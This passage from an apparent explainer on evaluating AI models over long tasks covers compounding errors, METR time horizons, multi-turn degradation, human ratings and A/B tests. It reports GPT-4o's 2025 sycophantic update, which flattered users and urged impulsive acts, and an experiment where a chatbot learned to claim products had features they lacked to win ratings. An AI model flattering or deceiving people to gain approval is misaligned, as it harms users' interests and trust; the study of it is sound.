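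A year later, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger as a remedy. The learner acts for itself, the expert says what they would have done in each state it reaches, and the learner trains on those answers too. The benefit depends on how well the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. If a wrong action loses at most *μ* points when the expert takes over immediately, the total loss is on the order of *εHμ*, which grows only in proportion to the task's length. If one action can ruin the whole run, *μ* is as large as *H* and the guarantee is no better than before.

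An identity used throughout this field shows which states matter. Let *V*<sub>A</sub>(s) be the average number of points that player A would earn from state *s* onwards, and let *Q*<sub>A</sub>(s, a) be the average if someone takes action *a* first and A plays the rest. The difference *Q*<sub>A</sub>(s, a) − *V*<sub>A</sub>(s), called the *advantage* of that action, measures how much better or worse the action is than letting A choose.

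Now let player B play a whole run. At each step, add the points B has earned so far to the points A would earn by taking over. At the start, this sum is A's average result, because A would play everything. At the end, it is B's actual result, because nothing remains for A to play. Each action by B changes the sum, on average, by the advantage of that action. The changes must therefore add up to the gap between the players:

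average result of B − average result of A = average, over B's runs, of the sum of Q<sub>A</sub>(s, a) − V<sub>A</sub>(s) at every step

In the ten-round planting game, a perfect player earns 60 points and a player who only harvests earns 20. The perfect player, B, plants four times and then harvests. If we assume the harvester takes over after each move, the four plantings have advantages of 16, 12, 8 and 4 points, and the later harvests have none. These add up to 40, the gap between the two players' scores.

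We can also reverse the roles and ask how much each harvest costs if a perfect player takes over afterwards. The answer depends on whose run supplies the states:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of harvesting, in the states the perfect player reaches | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Cost of harvesting, in the states the harvester reaches | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

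If an examiner gives the harvester ten questions taken from a perfect run, it makes four mistakes, which lose 20 points in total. In its own run, it makes eight mistakes and loses 40 points. The examiner finds only half of the gap, even with every answer marked correctly, because the perfect player has finished planting by round 5 and the harvester has not. Adding more questions from perfect runs wouldn't help.

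Foster and colleagues show that an imitator's shortfall in score relative to the expert can grow more slowly than the square of the task's length. They studied learners trained with *logarithmic loss*, which penalises a learner according to how unlikely it thought the expert's action was and is ordinarily used to train language models to predict text. The expert must always act the same way in the same state, the learner's available strategies must include the expert's, and the learner must use the same parameters at every step. Under these conditions, the shortfall for a given number of demonstrations grows only in proportion to the task's length, and doesn't grow at all if the total score has a fixed maximum. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not increase the shortfall. For experts who vary their actions, however, growth with the square of the length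 can be unavoidable.

This result concerns how well a learner can do with suitable training. The three-state example still applies, so an examiner who knows only a model's accuracy on an expert's states has no better guarantee about its performance in a full run. The examiner needs to know how much the model's errors worsen the outcome and whether it can recover from them.

### Failure rates over task length

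The experiments so far measure a task's length in steps that researchers have defined. METR instead measures it by how long the task takes a skilled person. It runs AI agents on software tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to their success rates and reports the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. METR would not count a long sum as a long task, because several people could easily divide it between them.

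Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results could be explained by a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. An agent's success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, like the amount of a radioactive substance over time, and its 50% horizon would be its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This is the *p*<sup>n</sup> model with minutes in place of steps. Ord took the rough fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing one part fails the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from errors.

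Under this rule, an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 of its 50% horizon, or about a third. In METR's 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were only a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons, so agents failed on short tasks more often than a constant error rate would predict.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had added a second number, *k*, that lets the failure rate change during a task. A value of 1 means a constant rate, and a value below 1 means a falling rate. Estimates of *k* for AI models clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for humans was about 0.37. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

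Zhao argues that METR's success curves can't support this conclusion either. Each task in the data has only one length, so a difference between short and long tasks may reflect a difference between easy and hard ones. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half eight hours. Across all of them, agents succeed on 71% of one-hour tasks, 25% of eight-hour tasks and 23% of nine-hour tasks. Someone who treated these as stages of one task would conclude that 29% of runs fail in the first hour but only 9% of the remaining runs fail in the ninth, even though the failure rate never changes within any task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

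METR's repeated runs show that tasks of similar length differ a great deal in how often a model succeeds at them. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and if GPT-5 had had an even chance on every task, only about 3% of tasks would have produced six successes or six failures. An average success rate of 50% is therefore a poor guide to any one task, and raising that average may mean solving new kinds of task rather than making fewer slips.

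Zhao used the repeated runs to account for differences in difficulty and found no clear sign that failure rates fall within a task. In METR's older data, the estimates suggested that the rate rose for all five of the strongest models. In the larger set that METR introduced in 2026, they suggested a rise for three of the five strongest models with suitable data. But when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with human participants, the results were unclear for all ten of the strongest models in the newer set.

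Even the clearer estimates assume that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao's experiment with chains of 24 and 48 steps found a case where the equivalent assumption is false. We can't tell from METR's data whether agents get worse as they work or whether long tasks are harder from the start.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond that, so a single failure rate per minute can't describe both ranges.

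The strongest models are also nearing the limit of what the tasks can measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Estimates of horizons at very high reliability are even less certain. Ord notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

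Zhao suggests that benchmarks that already repeat their runs could also record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, using short and long tasks that begin with the same steps. Examiners could then compare the same early work in tasks of different lengths, instead of inferring what happened from the final result.

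## The same problem stated at once and over several turns

Models may do worse on long tasks because the tasks are harder, or because their own earlier work interferes. Researchers can separate these causes by keeping the problem the same and changing only how they present it to the model. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave models questions from ordinary fixed tests, either whole or in pieces over several turns. On average, scores were 39% lower when the questions came in pieces.

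### Cutting up a question

One question is how many calories are in a batch of pastries. Andrew has made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins. A mini pastry has a third of the calories of a regular one, a regular roll has 600 calories and a regular muffin has 450. The answer is 200 × 200 + 300 × 150, or 85,000. In the split version, the first message is only a request to "calculate the total calorie count of Andrew's pastries", and each of the five facts follows in its own message.

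A language model first split each question into pieces and reworded them, and the researchers then checked and edited every question by hand. The first piece always gives the general aim, and the others have to make sense in any order. The researchers prepared 90 to 120 questions for each of six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software functions, solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising documents with citations.

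In most tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It could see the full question and the conversation so far, and after each reply it passed on at most one new piece, lightly reworded. If the tested model asked a relevant question, the simulated user could answer with the matching piece. Nobody told the tested model that more information was coming. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, and its best answer counted. So a model could try several times in the split version, but only once when it was given the whole question.

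Cutting and rewording a question might lose some of its content, which would lower scores however many turns the conversation took. To check for this, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces in a single message, as a bulleted list. The models' scores on these lists were 95.1% of their scores on the original questions. If the pieces had lacked a necessary fact, scores on the lists would have fallen sharply too.

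The simulated user's further rewording could also have lost information, and the lists do not test for this. However, when the researchers inspected a sample of conversations, they judged about 98% of them valid despite occasional slips, so faulty conversations were far too rare to explain a 39% drop.

### Lower scores and less consistent ones

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models and ran each question ten times in each format, for more than 200,000 conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the question was spread over several turns. GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.7 to 70.7 in maths and from 93.0 to 46.0 in database queries. Reasoning before answering had protected models from the effects of their own wrong totals in the dictionary task, but the two reasoning models tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others.

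The researchers divided the drop into two parts. For each question, they took the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores as its *aptitude*, or best-case ability, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles as its *unreliability*. Aptitude fell by about 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points out of 100.

Suppose a model's average on ten pass-or-fail problems falls from 90% to 60%. If it now solves six problems every time and the other four never, it has lost ability. If it solves nine of them about two times in three, it can still do everything it could before, but not reliably. The results look more like the second case. However, a pass-or-fail problem that a model solves in three runs out of ten gets the same aptitude score as one it solves in all ten. The small fall in aptitude therefore means that models could still solve most of the problems sometimes, not that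 they usually did.

### An answer given too early

In one conversation about the pastries, the tested model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. It assumed four kinds of pastry without asking what Andrew had baked, including a chocolate croissant and a raspberry mille-feuille, and estimated the calories in each. When the user mentioned cinnamon rolls, the model added them as a fifth kind and guessed 85 calories apiece. It added the muffins as a sixth, at 120 calories. When the user said that mini pastries have a third of the usual calories, the model adjusted its estimate for the croissant it had made up.

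The last two facts let the model replace its guesses, and it correctly worked out 40,000 calories for the rolls and then 45,000 for the muffins. But by then it was updating one item at a time on a list it had largely made up, and it gave 45,000 as its final answer without adding the 40,000 for the rolls.

More generally, models scored lower when they answered early. In maths and programming, they averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they first attempted one in the last fifth. This doesn't prove that answering early caused the failures, because models may answer early on some kinds of problem more than others.

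Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the cause more directly. They took 157 pass-or-fail conversations in which a model had failed a question given over several turns that it could solve when given all at once. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", then replayed the user's remaining messages. In 48.4% of the conversations, at least one replacement turned the failure into a success. Some of these conversations would have succeeded if rerun without a replacement, but in a check with one model, replacing a reply raised scores by about 8 points more than rerunning alone.

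A model's earlier replies can also help it. When Li and colleagues replaced all of them, scores rose by 22 points for function calls but fell by 13 for programming, perhaps because the discarded replies contained useful code.

The drop seems to occur when a model has to revise what it has already done, and the number of turns doesn't explain it alone. Laban and colleagues also had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate German documents that arrived two sentences at a time, and neither did noticeably worse than with the whole document. A new sentence doesn't make the earlier translation any worse, whereas a new fact about the pastries changes the total. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to a mismatch between what the user wants and how the model interprets it.

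### Restating the question and reducing randomness

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of reminding a model what the user had asked for. In one, every new message repeated all the earlier pieces of the request. In the other, after the last piece, a final message restated the whole request. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the question arrived | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
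| Original question, whole | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, repeating earlier pieces | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per turn, then a full restatement | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The full restatement recovered about half of the loss, but GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it received the same pieces in a single message with no conversation before it. The earlier exchange was evidently still lowering its score. The restatement also included the fact that the model's previous answers were wrong, which a real user might not know. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask for a summary of everything they have requested and take it to a new conversation.

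Reducing randomness helped much less with split questions than with whole ones. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 on whole questions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 on split ones. When the simulated user's temperature was also set to 0, unreliability on split questions was still 29.7. Models aren't perfectly repeatable even at this setting, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

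### Newer models

Models released since the original experiment still do worse when a question is split over several turns, though the gap has narrowed. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that accuracy dropped by an average of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%.

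When Li and colleagues used the same questions in September 2026, splitting them over several turns lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 14 points and Grok 4.5's by 16, compared with 19 for the much older GPT-4o. These figures aren't comparable with the 39%, because they are differences in points and count only the final answer. Grok scored highest on whole questions but did not have the smallest drop, so ranking the models by those scores would not have identified the one least affected by the splitting.

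### When later messages raise the score

Conversation can also improve a model's results. *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested models on 55 programming tasks from the DevAI benchmark. Each task has several requirements, some of which depend on others. In one task, the model has to load a set of tweets, clean the text, convert the words to numbers, train a classifier and save its accuracy to a file. A requirement counts as met only if the model has also met those it depends on.

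After the model's first attempt, another model acted as an interviewer. It could see a reference solution, the list of requirements and any errors from running the code. It then gave hints, and the tested model revised its program, until the interviewer judged the work complete or the rounds ran out. With GPT-4.1-mini as interviewer, the average percentage of requirements met changed as follows:

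| Model | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.8 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.0 | 45.6 |
| o3-mini | 55.8 | 56.7 |
| o4-mini | 50.6 | 58.9 |

Rontogiannis and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that single-turn tests severely underestimate what models can do. Two of the five models got worse, and o3-mini barely changed. Results also varied widely from task to task, and hints from a weaker interviewer, GPT-4o-mini, brought only marginal gains. But o4-mini recovered from many of its first failures and rose from third place to first, which a single-turn ranking would not have shown.

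The two experiments had different results largely because their later messages contain different information. In the split-question test, these messages contain only facts that the model would otherwise have had from the start, so it gains little from receiving them late. In the programming test, the model has the full task from the start, and the hints add information from the reference solution. One hint gave o3-mini the exact names of the dataset and configuration to load. All the models improved most on requirements like this, which concerned datasets and the software environment.

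The interviewer also tells the model what is wrong with its work, which the simulated user in the split-question test rarely does. GPT-4o's gain from the final restatement fits this explanation, because that restatement did say that earlier answers were wrong.

A fairer test of interaction would give another copy of the model the original task and the same hints in one message. If that copy did as well, the gain would come from the extra information and not from the chance to revise. GPT-4.1-mini did worse despite having more information, which suggests that revision can hurt performance.

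### What a simulated user leaves out

Simulated users make experiments on this scale practical. Laban and colleagues estimate that their main experiment cost about $5,000, and few people would agree to ask each of 15 models the same question ten times. But simulated users don't send every model exactly the same messages. In one example from *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which uses a similar method, the simulated user worded one clue in 11 ways over 15 conversations. Researchers need repeated runs to average out such differences.

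Simulated users are also more orderly than people. In the split-question test, they never change their minds, and they always supply every necessary fact by the end. Laban and colleagues therefore think real conversations go worse than their simulations. They cite a study in which people who had to convey a complete set of instructions through a chat succeeded only 34% of the time. But a real person might have objected as soon as the model brought up a croissant, and the correction might have saved the conversation. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

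*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses questions from real patients, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. But the follow-up is a different question and may be harder, so the drop doesn't establish that spreading a problem over several turns lowers scores.

Both experiments also fix the goal before the model's first reply. Andrew's pastries contain 85,000 calories whatever the model assumes. The model's replies can affect which fact or hint comes next, but they can't make the correct answer unreachable. The model can also withdraw a bad guess without penalty, whereas the manager of the battery company can't take back a year's research budget.

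Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) came closer to this situation in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They had 19 models make 20 edits in a row to documents such as accounting ledgers. Each edit began in a new conversation but used the document left by the previous one, so any damage carried over. Every second instruction was to undo the previous edit, so a perfect model would have ended with the original document. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost an average of about 25% of the content by the end.

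GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two edits, 91.5 and 91.1, but after 20 edits they scored 48.3 and 64.1. The researchers take this as evidence that short tests don't always predict the results of long ones. But such cases were unusual. The 19 models ranked in nearly the same order after two edits as after 20, with a rank correlation of 0.97, although a test that stopped after two edits would have badly underestimated the damage.

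## Human votes on single answers and consequences that come later

People usually rate a model's answer before acting on it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly because users in an early trial had liked it. Three days after completing the release, the company began to withdraw the update because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Several things went wrong at once, so a controlled experiment on shopping advice gives clearer evidence of what people miss when they rate an answer immediately.

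### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Late in a chat model's training, developers have it write many answers, score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several measures, called reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

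Before the release, the new version's results generally looked good on OpenAI's fixed tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat. They also looked good in A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Drawing on interviews with employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

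The staff who tried the model by hand were less satisfied. Some told the company that its behaviour felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that it prolonged conversations and praised the user too readily. But none of the checks that OpenAI required before a launch measured *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI launched the model on the strength of its favourable numbers, despite the impressions of a few testers.

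Users complained almost at once. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also found that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could endanger users in poor mental health. On the Sunday after the release, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, including the one the company restored.

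In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks, and promised to block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good and to give more weight to testers who use a model by hand. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. By August, according to OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

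The incident is good evidence that people can prefer a version of a model that serves them worse. It is much weaker evidence about long chains of decisions, because GPT-4o was not carrying out a plan whose early steps limited the later ones. Praise for a soggy cereal cafe is bad advice even before anyone rents the premises. Testers noticed the fault by talking to the model, and a fixed question set that scored answers one at a time could have caught it too. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so the failure came at least partly from what OpenAI chose to measure.

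### Ratings before and after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings that people gave immediately after receiving advice with ratings they gave after learning how it turned out. The main setting was an online shop offering three products. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and prefers to pay as little as possible. A chatbot can see all the products' features and prices, but the customer has to ask about them.

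The researchers scored the customer's actual benefit. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if the customer needs 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 1,438 / 1,860, or about 0.77.

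They then trained small open models to act as the chatbot. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and chose which of two shops had given better service. In one version of the training, it chose straight after the conversations. In the other, it chose after making its purchase and learning whether the product had the feature it needed. The simulated customer seems to have been realistic enough, since its choice of shop matched that of most human participants in all ten scenarios the researchers compared.

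Training on immediate choices made the simulated customers more satisfied but left them worse off. With one model, Llama 2 7B, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average benefit fell to −0.71. Since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, at least 71% of these customers must have bought something without the feature they needed. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features that they lacked or that the shop's data did not confirm. When the researchers trained the same model on choices made with hindsight, average satisfaction was 0.41 and average benefit was 0.18.

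Real people also could not tell the two kinds of chatbot apart at first. The researchers recruited 200 participants online and randomly assigned each to a version of Llama 3 8B trained on one of the two kinds of feedback. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

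| Chatbot's training | Rating at once | Rating with hindsight | Actual benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings differ by 0.05 points, a trivial gap given that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1. A leaderboard built on these ratings would have shown a tie. Among people who used the first chatbot, immediate satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how much they had benefited. Among people who used the second, the two were positively correlated.

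The first chatbot had learned specifically to win immediate approval, so the experiment shows what can happen when developers train a model on immediate ratings. It doesn't show that such ratings are equally uninformative about every model. The problem also occurs outside experiments, since OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly on users' immediate reactions.

Fixed tests detected some of the damage that immediate ratings missed. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if a given answer contains made-up information. On its question-answering part, Llama 3 8B scored 57% before the shopping training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after training with hindsight. An examiner without access to the customers' purchases could therefore have seen that something had gone wrong, but not how much it would harm the customers.

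### How much hindsight is enough

Liang and colleagues attribute the result to the chatbot's influence on customers' predictions. A person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that prediction depends partly on what the chatbot has just told them. The chatbot can raise its rating by making the customer too optimistic, but it can't change the actual outcome, such as whether the television they bought has 8K resolution. The simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate, provided they don't depend on the chatbot's claims. When the researchers had the small model simulate the outcomes itself, average benefit was still positive, at 0.12.

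In the shop, one fact settles whether the advice was good. Where consequences continue for a long time, raters may have to see many steps before their judgement is reliable. The researchers give a bound for this, in which each step's result counts for *γ* times as much as the one before, with *γ* between 0 and 1. Suppose a step can be worth anything from *r*<sub>min</sub> to *r*<sub>max</sub>. If a rater sees the first *n* steps, the part of the difference between two advisers that remains hidden is at most:

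γ<sup>n</sup> × (r<sub>max</sub> − r<sub>min</sub>) / (1 − γ)

The fraction on the right is the largest possible difference between two advisers over an endless run, so *γ*<sup>n</sup> is the share of it that the rater might still be missing. With *γ* at 0.9, 50 steps of hindsight leave at most 0.5% hidden, but with *γ* at 0.99 they can leave up to 61%. Hindsight therefore works well only when later results matter much less than early ones. In the battery simulation, a rater who had seen two annual reports would probably still have preferred the manager who neglected supercapacitors.

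Raters also see only the outcome of the choice they made. In one simulated conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950. A chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that only the $950 one was suitable, and the customer bought it. The racks adjusted as promised, so the customer had no reason to complain, even though the purchase scored only 0.81 by the researchers' measure. To discover the mistake, the customer would have had to know that the $770 dishwasher would also have met the need.

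### How long people inspect the work

Some consequences of a model's decisions are present in the finished work but take time to find. In a researcher's note published by METR (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote simplified, text-only versions of two card games, Slay the Spire and Balatro. The researcher played each for about two hours in March and judged both mostly playable. The Slay the Spire version had many faults, including a confusing map, cards with slightly wrong effects and enemies that behaved incorrectly, but the researcher could still defeat the final boss with some cheats.

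In July, the researcher examined the Slay the Spire version more closely and found further problems of moderate importance. Most were problems that take a while to appear, or that only an experienced player or close examination would reveal. The update gives no new score, and the first assessment had no strict marking scheme, so the change in the verdict can't be measured. The researcher's wider impression was that models' work often looks good at first and worse on inspection, whereas first impressions of human work tend to be more informative. If so, a quick comparison will favour a model over a human programmer, and may favour the model whose faults are best hidden.

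People who vote on web applications in Arena usually have much less than two hours. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, collected 6,858 votes in which a user had asked for a website or game, tried two models' versions and picked one. They kept only votes from people who had spent between one and ten minutes with the results. They then gave other language models different amounts of evidence and asked them to predict which version the person had preferred.

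Google's Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human choice 65.6% of the time when given only the programs' code, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a screenshot of the opening page raised agreement to 67.6%, and also adding a record of another model operating each application for up to 30 actions raised it to 69.1%. The total gain of 3.5 points is about 240 of the 6,858 votes. The extra material didn't help every judge, since GPT-5.6 Luna predicted votes about as well from code alone. Chi and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark, WebDevJudge, in which a program that operated websites did worse than the best judges of static material because it made errors in planning and carrying out its actions.

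Operating an application helped more clearly with finding faults. The researchers took 412 requirements from users' conversations about games that models had built, such as a character being able to stand on platforms, and checked by hand whether each feature worked. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified 71.1% of the broken features when it could play the game, and 63.0% when it could only read the code. For working features, its accuracy was almost equal, at 92.1% and 91.0%. A broken feature may look reasonable in the code and fail only when someone plays the game.

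These results partly support human votes. People who try an application before voting evidently respond to things that a reader of its code can miss. But the first experiment used the votes as its standard of correctness, so we can't infer from agreement with them whether voters overlooked faults that would have appeared in the second hour of use.

### What arena voters judge

The main advantage of a public arena is that its questions come from people who want answers to them. AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry for one release of Arena's data, says visitors' prompts are almost never reused across pairs of models, so contamination is less of a concern than with a fixed question set. Even *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which identified 27 private versions that Meta tested on the site before releasing Llama 4, acknowledges that an arena can in principle keep up with new capabilities and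 capture uses that a model's makers never expected.

Most votes concern a single turn. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, and reconstructed what each voter could see at the time. Only 15,552 of the votes, or 11.3%, followed a conversation of more than one turn. The share was higher in Search Arena, where the models can search the web. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) counts 5,103 single-turn comparisons out of 7,000 there, which leaves 27% with more than one turn.

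Votes on longer conversations can capture some effects of earlier answers. If a model's first reply gets the request wrong and its later replies never correct the mistake, the voter can mark the model down for the whole exchange.

The site may change the models during a long series of votes. LMArena (2025), now called Arena, analysed its votes from April to July 2025. About 70% were the first vote in their session, though a first vote could follow several turns. After each vote, a visitor to the redesigned site could continue the conversation, but with two newly drawn models. If the visitor had picked a winner, both new models received its answer as part of the conversation. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model continued from the answer on its own side.

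This arrangement is fair to both models because it gives them the same starting point, but a model need not continue from its own earlier answers. If one model's answer wins a vote but sends the conversation in a poor direction, another model may have to continue from there. The ratings depend on this context. When LMArena included the later votes, all the Gemini models scored lower and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher. The drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash was smaller when the previous answer came from another Gemini model. This suggests that some models are better at continuing from answers by models in their own family, although the pattern for OpenAI's models was mixed.

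Voters may also respond to how an answer looks. Zilinskas and colleagues compared votes with measurable features of the text, controlling for which model wrote it. With length, vocabulary and other features held constant, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning. Between two otherwise equal answers, that raises the chance from 50% to about 53%. A more varied vocabulary was associated with 17% higher odds. These differences are small for a single vote but can matter in a close ranking. When the researchers adjusted for all the measured features, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places.

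Headings and bold text may help a reader find the important part of an answer, and a longer answer may be more complete, so voters' preference for these features may not be a bias that the arena should remove. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the adjusted rankings did not clearly match other measures of ability better than the original ones did, and recommended publishing both. The association between bold text and votes was much weaker in conversations of several turns. People who keep talking to a model may pay more attention to the substance of its answers, but users choose whether to continue, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

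### Live experiments with real users

In a *live product experiment*, or A/B test, a company randomly gives different versions of its product to different users and compares what happens to those users afterwards, with no need for votes. Because the assignment is random, a difference between large groups is probably an effect of the version. A voter judges an answer before using it, but the company can check a week or six months later whether people finished their work, came back with the same problem or cancelled their subscription. This makes the experiment a much stronger test of delayed consequences than a vote, provided it runs long enough for them to occur.

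A test also has to measure the right later consequences. OpenAI's April test went beyond immediate ratings by tracking whether people came back, but that measure favoured the version the company later withdrew. People may return to a chatbot because it solved their problem or because it flatters them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people agreed to use ChatGPT daily. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use didn't necessarily cause these outcomes, because unhappy or lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, but the finding makes frequent use a doubtful measure of benefit. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it still paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, but cared more about whether they had done what they came for.

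Once OpenAI decided to look for sycophancy, it could measure it in live use. In early A/B tests of GPT-5's main chat model, the company found that sycophantic behaviour fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The tests measured the behaviour directly, so the results didn't depend on users noticing or disliking it.

Live experiments are harder to use for comparing models from rival companies, which rarely let outsiders assign their customers to different versions. They are also a slow and sometimes unethical way to learn about serious harm, because someone has to suffer the harm before the company can count it. They also compare whole versions of a product, so if people with one version are worse off after three months, the company knows that the version is probably to blame, but not which of its many earlier answers did the damage.

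## Restarting runs midway to measure what an early choice was worth

Researchers can test how much an early choice mattered by going back to a point in the middle of a run, trying different choices there, and letting the model play on. A lost game, like a live product experiment, doesn't show which decision caused the bad result, because the record doesn't include what would have happened after a different move. Comparing many games doesn't settle the question either, since poor openings may go with defeats only because weak players also play the rest of the game badly. In that case, a better opening would have changed little.

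### How a restart works

The examiner saves the state just before the choice, then has the model take action A and play to the end. Because the model's later replies vary, the examiner repeats this several times from the saved state, then does the same with action B. The difference between the two average results estimates how much more A is worth than B.

Suppose the model wins 12 of 20 continuations after A and 8 of 20 after B. The estimated advantage of A is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20 percentage points. With *n* continuations on each side, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in this estimate) is:

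√(p<sub>A</sub>(1 − p<sub>A</sub>)/n + p<sub>B</sub>(1 − p<sub>B</sub>)/n) = √(0.24/20 + 0.24/20) ≈ 0.155

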